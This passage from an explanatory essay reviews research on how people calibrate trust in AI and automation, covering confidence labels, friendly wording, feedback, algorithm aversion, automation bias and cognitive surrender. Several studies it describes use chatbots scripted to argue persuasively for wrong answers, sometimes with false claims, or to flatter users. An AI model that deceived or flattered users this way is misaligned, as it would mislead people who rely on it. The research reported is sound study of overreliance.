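Another of the researchers' tests avoids both problems by comparing a model only with itself. The model writes an example or non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation which it is. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 2% or less. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

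Tests of newer models show that success on one task can still be a poor guide to success on a similar one, though the tasks differ too much from earlier ones to show how far potemkin rates have changed. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) includes "trap" versions of calculations, for which the usual method gives the wrong answer. When a model had solved the original calculation, it failed the trap version 36% of the time in the weakest of nine set-ups and 3% in the strongest. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted the usual method would produce.

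One error in these calculations is much like the potemkin examples. A model's comments correctly described a quantity as the average over a layer, but the calculation used it as a flow through the surface. Someone who read only the comments would have had no reason to doubt the result. Still, the 3% failure rate suggests that the strongest models have nearly closed the gap between explaining a concept and applying it on tasks of this kind.

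Scores also vary a lot between concepts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested open models on visual puzzles grouped by the concept needed to solve them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 79.9% on puzzles about the centre of something and 17.7% on puzzles about whether things are the same or different. Gemma4-31B scored 80.0% and 44.1%. Some concepts may also be harder for people, but someone who had watched GPT-OSS-120B solve the centre puzzles would probably expect it to score much higher than 17.7% on the same-or-different ones.

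Users also can't safely assume that what they learn about one model applies to another. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. Claude passed the first stage every time and failed only at later stages, while Gemini passed the first stage only once. Five trials are too few to rank the models, but the models tended to fail at different stages.

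### Confidence labels and friendly wording

People may take an explicit confidence label at face value, just as they may trust an answer because of its style. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right for 10 of the puzzles.

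On eight puzzles, the advice was labeled high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, and it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. On the remaining five, the advice was labeled medium confidence.

The label had a large effect on whether bad advice misled people and on whether they benefited from good advice. Rough estimates from the published odds ratios suggest that people who had answered correctly abandoned their answer after wrong advice about a third of the time if the label was high and about an eighth of the time if it was low. Those who had answered incorrectly corrected themselves after right advice more than 60% of the time with a high label but only around 15% of the time with a low one.

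The high and low confidence labels correctly indicated whether the advice was right for only 8 of the 15 puzzles, little better than chance. Someone who knew this would have ignored them, but Fregosi and colleagues didn't tell participants how reliable the labels were. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was accurate made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

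The 20-point gain comes from puzzles where the label was always right. Real confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap, so the gain can't be used to predict what they would achieve. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the gap between 20 points and 2.

A friendly style is an even weaker sign of accuracy than a confidence label. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or use another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

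The warm style had no measurable effect on whether people checked the answers or on how many questions they got right, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03). These results are compatible because someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may choose another wrong option. Across all answers, right and wrong, the increase in agreement could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

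Yazan and colleagues stress the effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may simply have made people a little more agreeable in general. The evidence for any effect is modest, since the researchers tested several outcomes and only one reached the threshold. The two chatbots also differed only mildly in warmth, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7, so a colder chatbot might have shown a bigger difference.

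Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit them. Whether an answer was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked it. This fits what Steyvers and colleagues found, since readers who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't single out the wrong ones to check. Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

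People who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot agreed with it much less often. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Their scepticism may not have caused these differences, because participants rated the difficulty after answering, and some may have called a question difficult because they had just disagreed with the chatbot.

### Whether the systems understand

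*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* suggests that the potemkin examples may show that LLMs understand unevenly, rather than that they only seem to understand. Mancoridis and colleagues set a strict standard, which a model fails if it misapplies a concept even once. Few people would meet that standard for every concept they use. GPT-4o could also tell that its own words didn't rhyme, which suggests it had some grasp of rhyme.

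Current systems also differ greatly from ELIZA, which could only rearrange what the user typed. LLMs can write research-level proofs that pass a proof checker, and that ability is a good part of what people mean when they credit a mathematician with understanding. Someone who insists that understanding requires conscious experience can reject this, but would then have to accept that a system without understanding can be extremely competent, as Dennett's distinction allows.

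However this argument turns out, people can trust a system too much if it is better at the things they use to judge it than at the things they rely on it for. Suppose an LLM explains tax rules correctly 97% of the time but applies them to a particular shop correctly only 85% of the time. The shopkeeper can recognise a good explanation and expects the application to be equally good, as one might with a bookkeeper. If it were, accepting every answer without checking would be the cheapest choice, at $30 a question on average. At the true accuracy of 85%, it costs $150, which is $90 more than rejecting the answers and paying the bookkeeper $60.

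If the LLM were right 85% of the time at both explaining tax rules and applying them, the shopkeeper would see more bad explanations and have reason to be careful. Improving only the explanations could therefore leave the shopkeeper worse off. Uneven ability can also cause underreliance. If the LLM were right 85% of the time when explaining the rules and 97% when applying them, a shopkeeper who judged it by its explanations would pay the bookkeeper $60 for answers that would have cost $30 to accept.

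## How trust changes with experience

The shopkeeper could judge the LLM by counting how often its answers turn out to be right, rather than by its explanations. The count will be accurate only if the shopkeeper finds out about the wrong answers.

One common way to model this kind of learning is with a beta distribution, which sums up a belief about a system's accuracy in two numbers. Someone with the belief Beta(8, 2) expects as much from the system as if they had seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones. Their estimate of the chance that the next answer is right is

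8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80

Each confirmed right answer adds 1 to the first number, and each confirmed error adds 1 to the second. Four confirmed errors change the belief to Beta(8, 6) and lower the estimate to 8 / 14, or about 0.57. If nobody reveals the errors, the estimate stays at 0.80. If the user mistakes the four wrong answers for right ones, the belief becomes Beta(12, 2) and the estimate rises to about 0.86.

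Raising the estimate from 0.57 back to 0.80 would take 16 confirmed right answers, so a slow recovery of trust may be reasonable. Errors lower the estimate less when it is based on more experience. Someone who starts with Beta(80, 20) also expects the system to be right 80% of the time, but four errors lower that estimate only to 0.77.

In everyday use, people notice some errors and miss others. Suppose the LLM applies tax rules correctly 85% of the time, and the shopkeeper notices one error in five and counts every other answer as right. Over time, the shopkeeper will estimate the LLM's accuracy at about 97%, high enough to make checking look like a waste of money. More experience would make the shopkeeper more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 85%.

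### Advisers that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning in four experiments, with predictions and analyses registered in advance. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those five again.

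In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched. In the first two experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed to use false information.

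The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched to its answer in the fifth, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students got feedback, they relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no measurable difference to how much students relied on it.

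It may have been reasonable for 61% of students to follow an adviser they knew had been wrong four times in a row, because they had felt very unsure about the fifth question. If a confidence rating of zero meant a coin toss, as the researchers assume, students gave their own answers about a 60% chance of being right on average. Someone who still put the adviser's accuracy at 57%, like the user in the example above, would have found it hard to choose between the adviser's answer and their own.

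Students without feedback still had some evidence about the adviser, because they had felt very sure about the first four questions. When they disagreed with the adviser on these, an adviser that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time. They resisted some of the false claims, but this didn't make them trust the adviser less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

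The design also meant that students could not judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. They had been right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two, so the always-right and always-wrong advisers each agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Outside the laboratory, people are probably right more often than wrong about things they feel sure of, so they would be more likely to suspect an adviser that kept contradicting them.

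### Bare hints and human advisers

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the groups talked with the adviser, while the others saw only a one-line hint naming its answer.

| Type of advice and adviser's record | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
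|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, but in both cases the adviser's record mattered only when there was feedback. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance. Students may have learned whether the adviser's recommendation was a good sign of the right answer without developing any personal trust in the adviser.

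Feedback didn't always protect students from a wrong answer. It made them more resistant to an adviser with a bad record, but when it confirmed that an adviser had a perfect record, two-thirds of students then gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. A good record is a sound reason to trust an adviser more, but that trust also makes the adviser's next error more persuasive.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited American adults online and gave everyone feedback. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had been right either every time or half the time. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when it had been right every time and 55% when it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

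People may have given human advisers less credit for a good record because the advisers' explanations were poor. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, 83% of people followed GPT-5 when it disagreed with them, and 50% followed a human who disagreed. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits most of their results, but the third experiment suggests that feedback confirming an adviser was right can also build trust. The always-right adviser persuaded 67% of students with feedback and 38% without it, a large gap even for groups of about 50.

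### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

In the first experiment, false claims were no less convincing than true ones. GPT-4.5 succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a wrong answer in the final conversation and 76% when arguing for a right one, a difference that could be chance. If false claims had been less convincing, people without feedback would have had some protection.

Jones and colleagues then pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison. The LLMs succeeded 81% of the time with true claims and 71% with false ones. The researchers estimate that this advantage for true claims grew from about 1 percentage point for someone who had been 50% confident in their own answer to 17 points for someone who had been 90% confident. Bare hints showed no such advantage, so hearing the arguments seems to have helped confident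 people reject false claims.

This gives chatbot users limited protection, because they often ask about things they are unsure of. Expertise did not seem to help either. People who rated their knowledge of a subject highly gave more accurate answers at first, but they were no harder to persuade.

### How far these results reach

Unlike ordinary chatbots, the advisers were instructed to persuade. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may drop it when the user objects, and no popular chatbot is wrong every time. The participants earned nothing extra for right answers and had all five conversations in one session. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

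The high rates of persuasion are therefore a poor guide to everyday use. They also depended heavily on which questions were chosen. Without feedback, LLMs persuaded students to change 89% of the answers they were least sure of and 44% of those they were most sure of.

The finding that feedback helps people adjust to an adviser's record is more robust. It held whether students felt unsure or certain about a question. It also held for hints that contained no arguments, so the instruction to persuade can't explain it. The online adults relied less on GPT-5, too, when they learned that it had often been wrong.

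There is less evidence that people learn nothing without feedback. All of it comes from students at one American university, since everyone in the online experiment received feedback. The balanced questions also made unreliable advisers harder to spot, and the experiments can't rule out a small effect. Still, students who weren't told about the errors showed no sign of adjusting their reliance, even after four wrong answers in a row.

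### Aversion and appreciation

Seeing errors can also make people rely on a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people predicted how successful business students had been compared with their classmates. Depending on their group, participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

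The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for people's own, but people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the model beat the human.

Confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen its results and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in themselves stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whether or not they had seen their own results, although their errors were larger than the model's.

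In another study, 1,036 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its results expected about 15. It actually got 6 right. Seeing the model's errors made people's expectations more realistic, but they got worse at choosing between its rankings and their own. A good choice depends on how the two compare, and people also overestimated themselves. Those who had seen their own results expected to rank 8 or 9 states exactly right, but people actually got about 2.

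One possible reason people lost more confidence in the model than in themselves is that they have long experience of their own judgment, so a few more mistakes change their estimate of it only slightly. Suppose someone's belief about the model's accuracy follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution and their belief about their own follows Beta(48, 32), which gives estimates of 80% and 60%. After four errors by each, both estimates fall to 57%, even if the person has no bias against machines.

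This can't explain everything Dietvorst and colleagues found. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Even among people in the airline study who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, those who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it (55% versus 63%).

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this aversion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. People moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The results were similar for predictions about pop songs and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers asked to predict the results of the romance experiment expected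 people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues measured trust before people had seen the algorithm make a mistake, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how seeing mistakes changed that trust. In Dietvorst's studies, people who hadn't seen any results also chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers had often cited those studies as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

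The conversations with GPT-5 fit both findings. Among people whose adviser was right only half the time, GPT-5 won 74% of disagreements in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while human advisers went from 50% to 45%. GPT-5 lost more trust but still ended up at least as persuasive as the humans. People may therefore rely too much on a chatbot if they never see its errors, and too little on a better forecasting model because they see every error it makes.

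### How trust recovers and spreads

Early studies of how trust is lost and recovered used simulated milk pasteurisation plants, where operators could run equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray found that trust fell gradually after a fault and then recovered gradually. They later found that operators tended to take manual control when their confidence in their own skill exceeded their trust in the automation. As in Dietvorst's studies, people's decision to use the machine depended on their view of the alternative as well as their view of the machine.

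*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that operators trusted a controller less after any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. However, FORRT's database of replications lists a 2021 attempt to repeat the work as failed, because the results didn't match the original pattern.

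In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game in which a simulated AI answered 60 questions and gave a confidence score with each answer. Players decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned whether they were right. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

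The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, the 11th to 15th answers were all wrong but had confidence scores of 70% to 100%. The remaining 45 answers followed the normal pattern, but this group won 4.0 cents per question on them, compared with 5.2 cents for players who had seen no misleading scores.

After the 40th question, players who had seen the five confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% in the unaffected group. But they bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8. At 90% accuracy, players gain on average from every extra cent they bet, so this caution cost them money. They had probably become less sure of how to read the AI's confidence scores. This isn't quite the same as distrusting its answers, because players could also bet that an answer was wrong.

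One confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, a drop that could be due to chance, while three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents. In another group, the AI instead gave five correct answers with low confidence. Players' bets fell less, but their winnings dropped to 4.2 cents per question. An AI that shows low confidence in its correct answers can therefore harm later decisions nearly as much as one that makes confident errors.

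Dhuliawala and colleagues also mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put the confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, so more than half of the drop carried over.

This spread of distrust is reasonable if poor performance in one subject predicts poor performance in another. In the game it didn't, and players became too cautious about answers that were as reliable as before. LLM users may face the same difficulty, because a chatbot looks like a single system whatever they ask it. For example, someone put off by Gemini's bad references in the European Broadcasting Union's tests might also have stopped believing its facts, even though they were about as accurate as other chatbots'.

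## Why people stop checking

People adjust to a system's errors when they are told about them, but outside experiments they usually have to find the errors themselves, and they tend to check less once a machine is doing the work. This is sensible when a check isn't worth the effort, but people also skip checks that would be quick and worthwhile. Researchers have proposed four main reasons: checking takes effort, other tasks compete for attention, the machine seems more reliable than they are, and responsibility seems to have passed to the machine.

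More than one of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, paying them for right answers should help. If other tasks are distracting them, they should check well when they have nothing else to do. If they are deferring to the machine, they should side with it even when they can see the evidence against it. If they check less because they feel less responsible for the result, those who still feel responsible should make fewer errors.

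### Other tasks compete for attention

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers keep a target centred with a joystick and manage fuel tanks in a flight simulation, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 56% or 87.5%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. People caught 82% of the failures when reliability varied and 33% when it was constant.

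People caught nearly all of the automatic system's failures when watching it was their only task, even when its reliability was constant. So they were evidently able to monitor it and didn't find the work too tedious. When they also had to look after a joystick and fuel tanks, they seem to have stopped checking the system because they had seen no reason to.

Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links them through attention. Someone who pays too little attention to the gauges is prone to missing faults that the automation doesn't announce (omission errors) and to following instructions that the gauges contradict (commission errors). Most skipped checks have no bad result, so the habit of skipping them can grow stronger.

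### Silent failures and wrong instructions

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would notice without one. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to stay on target while watching four gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events.

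Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that it could be wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
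| All 100 | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They gained about 11 right responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 events the aid got wrong. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of those 12 events. The aid would have done more harm than good only if those events mattered at least 1.8 times as much as the rest. In a real cockpit they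 might well, because an unannounced engine fault is worse than a late radio call.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions even when these contradicted gauges they knew to be perfect. They thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Overestimating the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors, although students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44).

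Competition for attention only partly explains this. If the aid had freed students to concentrate on the joystick, their joystick scores should have improved, but the two groups' scores did not measurably differ. The groups also reported equal difficulty and effort. But these reports are a weak test of whether students were saving effort, because the questions were about how hard they had tried to be fast and accurate, not how often they had looked at the gauges.

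### Whether people defer to the computer

A person might follow a computer's wrong instruction without checking the gauges, or might check them and believe the computer anyway. To separate the two, Skitka put the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side on paper. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

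The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01. There was also no general preference for the computer in two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant. Skitka concludes that people in the flight experiments probably followed wrong instructions because they didn't check the gauges, which supports the explanation based on attention.

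The test was fairly easy on the students because they had the reliability of each source in writing and no other tasks. Deference could also begin earlier than these scenarios allow. Someone who assumes the computer is right has little reason to check the gauges, and would appear to be merely distracted.

In the scenarios, students preferred doing something to doing nothing. In the power plant story, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other indicated that all was well. Students leaned toward whichever source indicated a shutdown, whether it was the computer (0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). In the flight experiments, the aid's wrong instructions were always to act, while the gauges often implied that no action was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a readiness to act, which a wrong instruction from a human colleague might have triggered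 too.

### Who feels responsible

People often put in less effort in groups than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Someone using an automated aid may treat it as another member of the group and leave part of the job to it.

The students' answers after the flight experiment fit this idea. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). But someone who had simply done what the aid told them might well describe it that way afterwards.

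If responsibility is the problem, adding a second person may not solve it. Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped to watch the gauges and map. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But pairs did not do measurably better than people flying alone, and with this many crews, an improvement that large would probably have shown up. Perhaps each member relied on the other, or on the aid, to keep watch. The co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, so divided attention could explain the result equally well.

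In the same experiment, telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. An unannounced event doesn't prompt people to remember what they learned, as a wrong instruction does.

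In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported a study of airline pilots in a flight simulator. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may mean that it is hard to impose a sense of responsibility, or that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there and would have confirmed the automation's message, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is unreliable.

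### Taking a chatbot's answer

Chatbot users don't usually have a second task to attend to, so distraction is a less likely reason for them to skip checking an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Everyone answered seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

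Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give a short explanation and either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

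| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, averaging 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. Those who received more wrong advice were not measurably less confident.

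Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer *cognitive surrender*. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately delegates part of a task as a step in their own reasoning, as with a calculator. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. People overrode it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, which they count as offloading. In the other 7% of cases, people overrode the chatbot but still got the puzzle wrong.

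This classification is based on what people answered, not how they reached the answer. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who decided that the ball costs 10 cents and then saw that the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having surrendered. The 73% therefore includes people who would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

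The fall in accuracy is a safer measure of the harm because it compares people with and without the chatbot. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 points across all the puzzles on which the chatbot would have been wrong, including those on which people never consulted it. If an unused chatbot does no harm, accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it. If they would otherwise have solved 46% of these puzzles, the same rate as people working alone, they lost more than half of their right answers.

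People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds more than tripled with each standard deviation increase in trust. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people defer to a presumed authority. In the older experiment in Lee and See's review, by contrast, people who scored high on a scale of complacency caught more of the automation's failures. The results differ possibly because the trusting people in Shaw and Nave's experiment had no feedback to help them adjust their trust. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, as one would expect if resisting a wrong answer takes some ability to find the right one.

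### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They consulted the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% without the limit, and followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 75%. If people used the chatbot to save time, the limit should have made them rely on it more. But consulting a chatbot also takes time, which may be why they didn't use it more.

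The time limit made it harder to recover from wrong advice. In the pooled results, the share of wrong advice that people overrode with a right answer fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6%, but the share they followed rose by only about 4 points. Most of the drop came from people who didn't accept the chatbot's answer but failed to produce a right one in time.

The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. Because everyone in this group received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

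With payment and feedback, people also did better without the chatbot, solving 64% of the puzzles instead of 42%. Many had apparently not been trying their hardest before, which supports the explanation based on effort, though the feedback may also have taught them to expect a trick. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 points from this higher baseline, compared with 12 points without payment and feedback, but the difference could easily be chance because each person solved only one puzzle alone. So although people rejected more bad advice, they didn't clearly lose fewer right answers.

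### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether people still decline when AI advice is available. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could ask an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

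In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the LLM declined 6%. The LLM had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies (Study 1b). In that version, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with the LLM declined 3%.

The next three experiments added payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically next to each question, as AI summaries do in many search engines.

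| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to an LLM answered more questions but got fewer right. The LLM therefore led some of them away from right answers they would otherwise have given.

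Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, people's confidence averaged 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, it averaged 75.9, although they got 10% right. People who declined to answer presumably reported low confidence, which would have lowered the average without AI. But even if they had all reported zero, those who answered would have averaged only about 36.

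Advice that people hadn't asked for had much the same effect as advice they had requested. This is partly because unpaid participants in Studies 2 and 3 had asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, so showing it automatically changed little. In the unpaid part of Study 4, people seem to have copied nearly all the advice they saw. One or two of the 18 stored replies were right according to the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied every reply would have got between 6% and 11% of the questions right. Participants got 7% right.

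Payment helped people with AI a little, raising the share of right answers by about 6 or 7 points in each experiment and the share of "I don't know" answers by at most 6 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no such weakening. AI had a large effect on how often people declined, and payment had a small effect that was largely independent of it.

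When people could choose whether to ask the LLM, payment made them ask less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3 without payment). This can't fully explain the improvement in accuracy, because payment also doubled the share of right answers in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice. Some people in Study 4 must have rejected advice they would otherwise have accepted. They might have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record, but in Studies 3 and 4 payment didn't improve the accuracy of people without AI, who had at least as much reason to search.

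Even when they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, people with AI answered far too often. Under those terms, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with t = 0.5. In Study 3, paid participants without AI answered about 59% of the questions and got 45% of those right, which would cost them about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI answered 92% and got 17% of those right, which would cost them about 36 cents.

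### Whether the participants were being reasonable

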